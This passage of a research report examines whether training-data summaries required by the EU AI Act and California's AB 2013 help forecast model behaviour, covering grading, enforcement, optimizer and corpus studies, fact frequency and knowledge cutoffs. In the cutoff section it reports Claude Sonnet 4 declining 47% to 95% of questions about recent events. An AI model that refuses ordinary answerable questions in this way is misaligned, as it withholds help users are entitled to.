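Some of the Institute's statements about its methods also support predictions about the model's behavior. It used a classifier to remove toxic documents and a technique called Goldfish loss to discourage memorization. Training normally adjusts the model to predict every token, but Goldfish loss skips about one in 50. The model isn't trained to predict the skipped tokens, so it should rarely be able to reproduce a long passage word for word, and an outsider can test whether it does. The Institute described Goldfish loss in an optional field, so another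 developer could use the same technique without disclosing it.

The Apertus summary also has gaps. The Institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and for creating synthetic data but gave no details about either. Readers can't tell from the form which model wrote the synthetic text, whereas OpenAI at least partly disclosed this.

### What the published grades measure

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that tracks the summaries, listed 80 of them by early December 2026. The Lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating the rest. The site also listed 46 models that, on the Lab's preliminary analysis, needed a summary but didn't appear to have one.

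The original Apertus release got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the lowest grades, D and F.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the form into 242 small checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second person verifies the scores. Important checks count for more. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and it measures how useful the summary is to people who want to act on their rights, such as copyright holders.

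These grades don't measure how well a summary predicts a model's behavior, and weren't meant to. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for its summary of a model trained only on licensed data, although the Commission asks for very little about such data. Blankvoort and colleagues leave out questions that don't apply, so a developer isn't penalized for omitting what the Commission never asked for. That is fair to the developer, but a forecaster still wouldn't know what is in the corpus. All six OpenAI summaries that the Lab has graded received the same C+ and D+, including those for an image generator and the small GPT-5.4 Nano.

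The second Apertus summary shows how much individual fields can affect the grades. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it C and C+, largely because the crawler section scored close to zero. The synthetic-data section got full marks, even though the Institute had ticked "yes" and left out the details there too. By December, the Lab's overview showed B+ and A+. Readers interested in the model's behavior already had the same named datasets when the grade was C.

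Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet validated the method with copyright holders, developers or regulators. "Correctness" also has a limited meaning for a closed model, because evaluators have the document but not the corpus.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Most large developers ignored the rule in its first year, when there was no penalty for doing so. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and one similar document, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Lab's count of summaries reached 39 in the first week of August and has since doubled.

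The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For breaches of the summary requirement, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing. The whistleblower tool could matter a lot for the accuracy of summaries, since an employee may know that a summary is false when no outsider could tell.

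Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Those answers would probably be better evidence of danger than the training-data summary, but they go to the Commission.

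Enforcement may make the forms more complete but not much more reliable. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, and could presumably object if the developer gave categories instead of the requested domain names. But the European Commission says the Office will not check whether particular content was in the training data. OpenAI filed its categories nine days after the first formal requests went out.

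### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to generative AI. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, list what developers must publish:

- the sources of the data and the purpose each serves
- the approximate number of data points
- how and when they collected the data, and whether they bought or licensed it
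- whether it includes personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- how they cleaned or otherwise processed it
- whether and how they used synthetic data

In theory, some of California's questions might be more useful to a forecaster than the EU's. A developer that explains the purpose of each source hints at the abilities it wanted the model to have, and a description of how it processed the data could mention that it removed dangerous but legal material. Legislators who supported the law hoped that disclosure would reduce bias and false answers. The California Labor Federation, another supporter, worried about biased systems in hiring and in evaluating workers.

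The bill became much less detailed as it went through the legislature. After industry objections about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give numbers as general ranges. They didn't create a standard form, so developers can publish the information however they like.

Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published disclosures. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for generative AI services across Ads, Pixel, Search, YouTube and Gemini, which says the datasets "may include or reference" protected material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data.

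Google's statement barely helps readers tell its products apart, because it would be equally true of a model that writes advertisements and one that helps with laboratory work.

xAI went to court instead. In a federal complaint filed in 2025, it argued that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. It said that competitors would get a roadmap to its methods, while the law didn't make clear how consumers would benefit. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the documents other companies have published, since nobody could rebuild Gemini from Google's paragraph. It would be a stronger objection to a law that required the exact mix. xAI has since published EU summaries too, and the Lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C on both measures.

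xAI's point about consumers is harder to dismiss. A disclosure vague enough to protect a company from its rivals may also be too vague to help anyone else.

### Whether a minimal form is worth having

Shen and colleagues make a broader version of that criticism. They describe three fallacies in disclosure policy: that the required information is enough to achieve the policy's goals, that developers will supply it accurately, and that publishing it will change anything.

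On the first, they match each goal to the access it requires. For instance, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole corpus to judge whether data represents a population, and neither law provides either. They add that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for flawed data during training, for example by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

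Training data can still be useful evidence. If an auditor verifies that a corpus lacks specialist texts, that finding can show that a dangerous capability is much less likely, though still possible. But many answers on the EU form would be the same for models that behave very differently.

The second criticism applies much more strongly to California. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Enforcement would probably come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. A developer who admits to using copyrighted books could face an expensive lawsuit, so a vague disclosure may be cheaper than a specific one. That is less likely in the EU, where the fines are much larger.

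Fines don't help much if regulators can't detect false statements. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American nutrition labels, which inspired some of the proposals for documenting datasets. In 1994, US regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped random checks. Statements about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because most are too general to verify from the model alone.

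The third criticism is that ordinary consumers won't study a technical summary, and they may have no alternative if every capable model uses similar data. Developers can also satisfy a rule by overreporting. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. Similarly, a developer can write that its data "may include" everything. That is true of nearly every corpus, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

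The EU's form can be defended as a starting point. The European Commission calls it a "common minimal baseline", and developers may add to it. A short form is also easier for small firms to complete. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend standard formats and intermediaries who can interpret disclosures for the public, and the EU now has both, including the Lab as an intermediary. Standard questions also make evasive answers easier to identify. It was possible to show that OpenAI had left out domain names because the form has a field for them.

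So far, though, a developer's refusal to name its sites doesn't help a forecaster distinguish between models, because nearly all developers refuse, whether or not they have something to hide.

The Commission has said it may revise the form in light of experience, and a few more questions would make the form much more useful for predicting behavior. It could ask whether developers removed dangerous but legal material, and on which subjects. The answers would probably reveal little of commercial value, and some developers might be glad to advertise them. Approximate shares of data by source would reveal more, but Meta gave this breakdown for Llama 1 in only seven numbers. Developers would most resist questions about rewarded tasks, because they compete heavily on post-training. They might still be able to describe the tasks and what the scoring favored in broad terms, without giving competitors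 the tasks themselves.

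## Whether training data predicts model properties better than optimizer settings do

Even a complete description of a corpus would be of little use for predicting a model's behavior if that behavior depended mainly on the developer's other decisions. Two companies could train on the same text and end up with different models because they chose different training settings, which a summary of the data doesn't mention. In experiments so far, the corpus has affected performance on standard tests much more than most of these settings have, though the choice of optimizer is the main exception.

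### Architectures, optimizers and seeds

A model's architecture is how its parameters fit together and what calculations the software does with them. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with the ones before it. Mamba, an alternative design, processes text in order and keeps a compressed record of earlier text.

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of predictions. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, and takes larger steps for parameters that affect the loss more. Adam also scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, is a version of Adam that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole tables of parameters and evens out each update so that a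 few strong patterns don't dominate it.

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model's parameters. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the training text.

### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of these choices. They trained small models of two architectures, Mamba and Llama (a transformer), on three corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu (selected educational web pages), and a version of the Pile (curated English documents) without copyrighted material. They also downloaded models that other developers had trained on these or similar corpora. In total they analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

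For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on standard tests. Test loss here depends on how much probability the model gives the correct answer after reading the question. Plotting one loss against the other produces a curve, and a model moves down it as training continues. The researchers then changed one factor, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. This relationship between losses is called loss-to-loss scaling, and a simple law fits it well:

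L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

- L_x is the model's loss on one dataset, such as general web text, and L_y is its loss on another, such as a test.
- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on this corpus could approach on those two datasets, given unlimited size and data.
- K sets how steep the curve is, and κ (kappa) sets how it bends.

The researchers estimated E_x and E_y from how losses fell as models grew and trained on more text. They then fitted K and κ using 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration.

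Changing the corpus moved the curve far more than any other change. The area between the old and new curves was 0.22 for a change of corpus, 0.02 for a change of architecture, model size, optimizer settings or context length (how much text the model can take in at once), and 0.01 for a change in how the software splits text into tokens.

This roughly tenfold difference depends partly on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Their three corpora were quite different, whereas the optimizer settings were all within normal practice: two learning rates, two learning rate schedules, and two weight decay values. A smaller change to the data, removing duplicates from the Pile, moved the curve only slightly. The researchers also meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but they left out the Adam runs because these generally failed to converge. The experiment therefore shows that AdamW's settings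 matter little, but not whether the choice of optimizer matters.

### Equal training loss, unequal test loss

In an invented example, a developer trains one model on textbooks and another on chat forums, and both reach a training loss of 2.5. For each corpus, the lowest possible training loss, E_x, is 2, and the exponent, κ, is also 2. Each model is therefore 0.5 above E_x, which gives 0.25 when squared. If K is 4 and E_y is 1 for the textbooks, that model's test loss is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2. If K is 6 and E_y is 1.5 for the forums, the other model's test loss is 6 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 3, even though its training loss is the same.

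If the developer trains the forum model for longer and its training loss falls to 2.1, its test loss drops to 6 × 0.01 + 1.5 = 1.56, which is better than the textbook model's 2. Computing power determines how far a model gets down the curve set by its corpus. A forecaster who knows only the corpus therefore can't say which of two models will do better if one developer spent much more on training.

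Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results include a real case like the first half of this example. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens.

| Corpus | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
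| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models were equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages did far better on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The other, trained on C4, was slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Replacing Llama with Mamba made much less difference. Someone who knew only that one corpus was educational could probably have predicted the direction of the MMLU result, though not its size.

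These results may not extend to today's leading models, which are far larger than the ones tested. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had at most 420 million parameters, and the ones they downloaded had at most 20 billion. A predictable loss also doesn't guarantee a predictable score. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though the law fitted its loss just as well there as elsewhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. None of these tests measures dispositions such as flattery, which may not follow from the makeup of the corpus at all.

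### Earlier evidence from image models

The method came from research on computer vision. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its accuracy fell unusually little on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Most models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newer version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP lost 6.

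Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested which of CLIP's differences from earlier models made it more robust to distribution shift. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one set of models on the images with these captions and another on the same images with the usual labels, so any difference in robustness had to come from the training method. The caption-trained models were no more robust than the others. The researchers also found little or no effect from the amount of data, the training objective or the use of text prompts at test time, and concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

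The data therefore mattered more than the method in two quite different kinds of model. But in both cases the researchers learned this by training models on the data, which an outsider who has only the documentation can't do.

### Ranking corpora with small trial runs

If a corpus has a consistent effect, small models trained on it should indicate how larger ones will turn out. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds. It ranked the corpora by the performance of small models, typically with 150 million parameters, and compared that ranking with the one at 1 billion parameters. The two rankings agreed on which of two corpora was better about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolated from several sizes, were no more efficient.

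The success rate varied a lot by subject. Results from small models predicted performance on easy science questions with very little computing, but rankings for two mathematics tests stayed close to chance. For code, the predictions were poor when the researchers counted correct answers, but their accuracy rose to about 80% when the researchers used the probability the small model assigned to the correct answer. An outsider can therefore expect the corpus to be a better guide to some abilities than others, even in small models.

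The learning rate can change which training corpus gives better results. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. On this evidence, a claim that one of these corpora is better needs to specify the learning rate.

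Wang and colleagues point out that developers normally tune these settings to suit their data, so corpora should be compared with each at its best settings. They approximated this comparison with little compute by training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 corpora, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking for tuned models of 1 billion parameters. If a developer has tuned its training competently, outsiders probably don't need to know the learning rate.

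### When the optimizer changes what a model learns

Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer from their results that two models with the same training data and similar training loss will do similarly well on tests. The best reason to doubt this is that loss measures only a model's predictions, and many sets of parameters can produce the same predictions.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that models with nearly the same loss can differ in how useful they are for other tasks. They used artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to reduce that usefulness, and the losses were almost identical, at 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained simple classifiers to predict a hidden feature of each sentence's structure from the models' internal representations.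 The classifier was right 89.9% of the time for the normal model and 83.1% for the other. A lookup table of the exact probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss by definition, scored 71.2%.

No developer would sabotage a model like this, and models trained on real text don't get so close to the lowest possible loss. But ordinary choices had similar effects in these experiments. Larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, and performance kept improving after the loss stopped falling.

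Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that an architecture determines which solutions are possible, but the optimizer helps determine which of them training will reach. In one of their examples, a small network was trained to recognize handwritten digits, one pair after another. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair it was trained on, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how parameters affect one another, it still recognized some of the earlier digits. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments, and they provide little basis for conclusions about large language models.

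Recent work on Muon is harder to dismiss because developers including DeepSeek now use this optimizer for full-scale training. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters on the same data with either Muon or Adam. The Muon models performed better on corrupted text and, after fine-tuning, on new tasks.

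*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that this advantage can reverse, based on nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. Muon always achieved the lower pretraining loss. But once the models had trained on enough text, the AdamW models learned new tasks better and forgot less of their earlier training. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. Developers typically train on far more than 10 tokens per parameter, so AdamW might well have the advantage at frontier scale, but nobody has published a test of this. The two studies may disagree partly because Li and colleagues also counted forgetting.

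Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Fine-tuning disturbs these scores, and a correct prediction is more likely to stay correct if its score is far above the others, relative to how widely the others are spread. By this measure, Muon models had the larger lead when training data was limited, while AdamW models had the larger lead when there was a lot of it.

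This is the strongest evidence against relying on the corpus alone. The data was the same, but the model with the better pretraining loss became the worse one after fine-tuning, which nearly every commercial assistant goes through. How well an optimizer works in fine-tuning also depends on which one was used in pretraining. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon gives worse results than continuing with Adam, apparently because the switch disrupts what the model has learned. The damage was smaller when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the model.

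Optimizers may still have little effect on how quickly models improve with more data. *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers on a toy version of a language model's final layer. Progress during a training run differed greatly between optimizers. With Adam, for example, the model quickly became confident but was slow to correct errors in which answers it favored. Yet when the researchers tuned each optimizer for the amount of data available, the best loss always fell in proportion to D^(−1/3), where D is the number of training examples, so eight times as much data halved the loss.

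One optimizer can still outperform another by a constant factor under this rule. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, since two models can improve at the same rate while learning different things. It suggests that an outsider who doesn't know the optimizer could estimate the benefit of more data, but not how well the model will respond to fine-tuning.

### How much the random seed matters

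Some differences between models would remain even if a developer published its data, code and every setting except the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained on the Pile using ten seeds. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly varied between seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

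The models agreed much less on individual questions. Agreement between seeds was only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so two models with nearly the same score often got different questions right. Gender-bias scores also varied widely, though the researchers suspect this is due more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias.

Seeds can also obscure differences in accuracy. In DataDecide, results for 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds, so forecasters should give little weight to predicted differences smaller than that. The corpus can help forecast a model's average score, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a particular model will answer a particular question.

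### From the data to a description of it

Almost all of this evidence concerns the effect of the data itself, and a description of the data may omit what produced the effect. For example, FineWeb-Edu and C4 are both filtered from Common Crawl, but the models trained on them performed very differently on MMLU. A developer who made either corpus from the original archive could truthfully write "Common Crawl" on the EU form, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

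The shares of different sources can support more exact predictions, if someone has worked out what each share does. In 2024, Ye and colleagues proposed a data mixing law, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes. For a model of fixed size and a fixed length of training, it predicts the loss on each type of text:

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + …)

Here L_i is the loss on text of type i, and r_1, r_2 and so on are each source's share of the training data. Each t measures how much one source raises or lowers that loss, with negative values for sources that lower it. c_i sets the lowest loss, and k_i sets the scale. Suppose that for mathematical text c is 1, k is 2, and only the share of mathematics matters, with a t of −3. Raising that share from 10% to 20% cuts the predicted loss from 2.48 to 2.10, and raising it to 40% cuts it to 1.60.

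Later laws include more of the factors that vary between real models. BiMix, described in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), adds the length of training. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the mix, the model's size and the number of tokens. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also accounts for model size and extends the method to predicting test accuracy.

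One source's share of the training data is rarely enough to predict a model's loss on that kind of text, however. *RegMix* (2024) found a simple relationship between the two for one set of mathematics problems, but not for most other sources, because the sources affect one another. Knowing that 17% of a corpus is code is therefore more useful alongside the rest of the breakdown.

Developers also have to estimate the coefficients by training small models on their own data. The results of such experiments don't carry over well to larger scales, a problem that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) addresses. An outsider would need both the coefficients and the mix, and the EU doesn't require developers to disclose either.

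Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, come closest to measuring how much a published description helps predict a model's performance. They collected details of 92 open models from papers, blogs and model pages, including the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing in the training data. Adding these details to each model's size and number of training tokens improved predictions of the models' scores on 12 tests by 3% to 28%.

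The improvement in prediction can't all be attributed to the data shares, because the added details also included the architecture and features of text that the models had generated. But many developers had published only part of the breakdown, so fuller disclosure might have helped more. The analysis also found that models did best across language and programming tasks combined when code made up about 15% to 25% of their data, and that those with a larger share of web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness. These are correlations among models that differed in many other ways, so they are better suited to making a rough forecast for a new model than to predicting what would happen if its developer changed the mix.

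## Predicting what a model knows from how often facts appear in its data

The shares of code, books and web text in a corpus support rough forecasts of a model's average scores, but predicting whether the model knows a particular fact requires a count of the documents that mention it. Developers almost never publish such counts. Many do disclose when they stopped collecting data and which languages it covers, which also affect what a model knows.

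### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) identified the subject and answer of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the subject is Dante and the answer is Florence. The researchers used software to tag the people, places and things in every document of the training corpus, then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question. They grouped the questions by this count and plotted a model's accuracy for each group.

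For BLOOM, an open-data model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. It was important to count documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Among subject-answer pairs that shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, had no correlation with accuracy. Even the joint counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 matching documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

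People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on rare facts isn't due to harder questions. A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence that the number of documents matters. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, deleted every relevant document for a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

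In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in arithmetic, even though a model that has learned the general method should do equally well with any number. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved examples followed by a multiplication problem. It was 78 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of numbers that appear most often in its training corpus than on the tenth that appear least often. The gap for addition was 17 points. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so frequency may not account for the whole gap in multiplication.

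For images, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compared 34 models on 4,029 concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training examples of it grew by the same factor. The trend held after they removed the 50 million training examples that most resembled the tests.

### Rare facts in current models

Kandpal's team projected from BLOOM's results that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. That projection now looks too pessimistic, although newer studies use different questions.

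Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can produce when asked. They checked storage by giving the model the passage leading up to a fact and having it supply the missing part, and checked recall by asking about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered immediately. Reasoning before answering cut the failures to 11–12%.

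Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. With reasoning, those figures rose to 96% and 83%. For a leading model, finding a fact in the corpus is therefore good evidence that the model can produce it in some context, and the number of times the fact appears mostly helps predict how easily the model can do so. This may not hold for every obscure document, since even a little-read Wikipedia page covers something fairly prominent.

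Calderon's team used page views as a stand-in for frequency. Two studies of small open-data models instead counted occurrences in the training corpus itself. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than 50 documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. *LMEnt* (2025) also reports better recall of frequent facts, but concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

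Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 open-weight models, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the number of parameters, in billions.
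- S is the number of publications on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training data.
- σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million publications and 0.25 on one with a thousand. Model size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and frequency explained another 18%. By this formula, making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as having about 1,600 times as many publications on the topic. A forecaster who has the counts but not the model's size lacks the better predictor, and developers of closed models rarely disclose size. Recall depends on size strongly enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from how well they recall obscure facts.

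Frequency may also be a weaker predictor of what the strongest models know. DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on so many topics that its scores had almost no correlation with the number of publications. But it still scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications.

### Cutoff dates

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed why a model's cutoff date can fail to separate the events it knows about from those it doesn't. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

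A model's effective cutoff depends partly on how many copies of each version of a text are in its training data. The training data for RedPajama, an open-data model, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its corpus came from before 2023, because web crawls contain many old copies of articles and deduplication software often missed copies that differed slightly. Models trained on the Pile, by contrast, matched their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020, since the Pile's makers had deliberately included that version three times.

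In more recent tests, stated cutoffs are often, but not always, close to the estimated ones. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It estimates the first month in which a model's accuracy has dropped to its later, lower level.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | First month at the lower level |
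|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

If GPT-6 Astra's knowledge had ended cleanly on April 30, its first low month would have been May. OpenAI's EU summary says that crawling ended in May and that the last data was collected in August. The May date would have been a better guide to what the model knew. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because the estimate moved as far back as March when the researchers resampled the questions.

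Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. The model's accuracy fell from 37% on facts from January 2025 to 27% on facts from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The EU form asks for the date of the last data collected, which can therefore be months later than the date when the model's reliable knowledge ends. Cutoffs also vary by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy dropped to its lower level starting with facts from March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy.

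*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps between stated cutoffs and drops in accuracy on general news. OpenAI gave a mid-2024 cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's accuracy dropped for events after September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped for events after February 2023 and again for those after December 2024, although Anthropic gave a cutoff of January 2025. One possible reason is that fewer documents had accumulated about recent events. Another is that developers train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of questions about the period between its two drops and 95% of questions about later events.

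A model may also know about events after the disclosed date. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's EU summary says the company collected some of the data for V4 Flash no later than about May 2025, while an audit using *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests recall of dated outcomes, put the effective cutoff in July. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the release date is the only firm limit on what a model without search tools knows.

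### Language shares

A language's share of the training data is a fair predictor of a model's performance in that language, but the other languages in the data matter too. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small models on mixes of English, Dutch and Chinese and found that a language's share explained about half of the variation in scores. After fine-tuning, share explained 37% of the variation for English and Dutch and only 14% for Chinese.

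In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training experiments to predict a model's loss in each language. A formula based on model size and the amount of text in that language explained 70% of the variation. Adding the amount of text in all other languages raised this to 98%. Prediction is harder for an outsider looking at a new model, because its mix of languages will differ from those used to fit the formula. On unfamiliar mixes, the best version explained 82%, and it needed separate figures for the languages that most often accompanied the target language. Languages helped each other most when they shared a script or a family.

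The amount of text in a language matters as well as its share of the corpus. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 25 to 400 languages and found that adding languages need not hurt the others if each has enough tokens. A 1% share is 170 billion tokens in a 17-trillion-token corpus but 10 billion in a 1-trillion-token corpus. Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra give neither the amount nor the share for individual languages.

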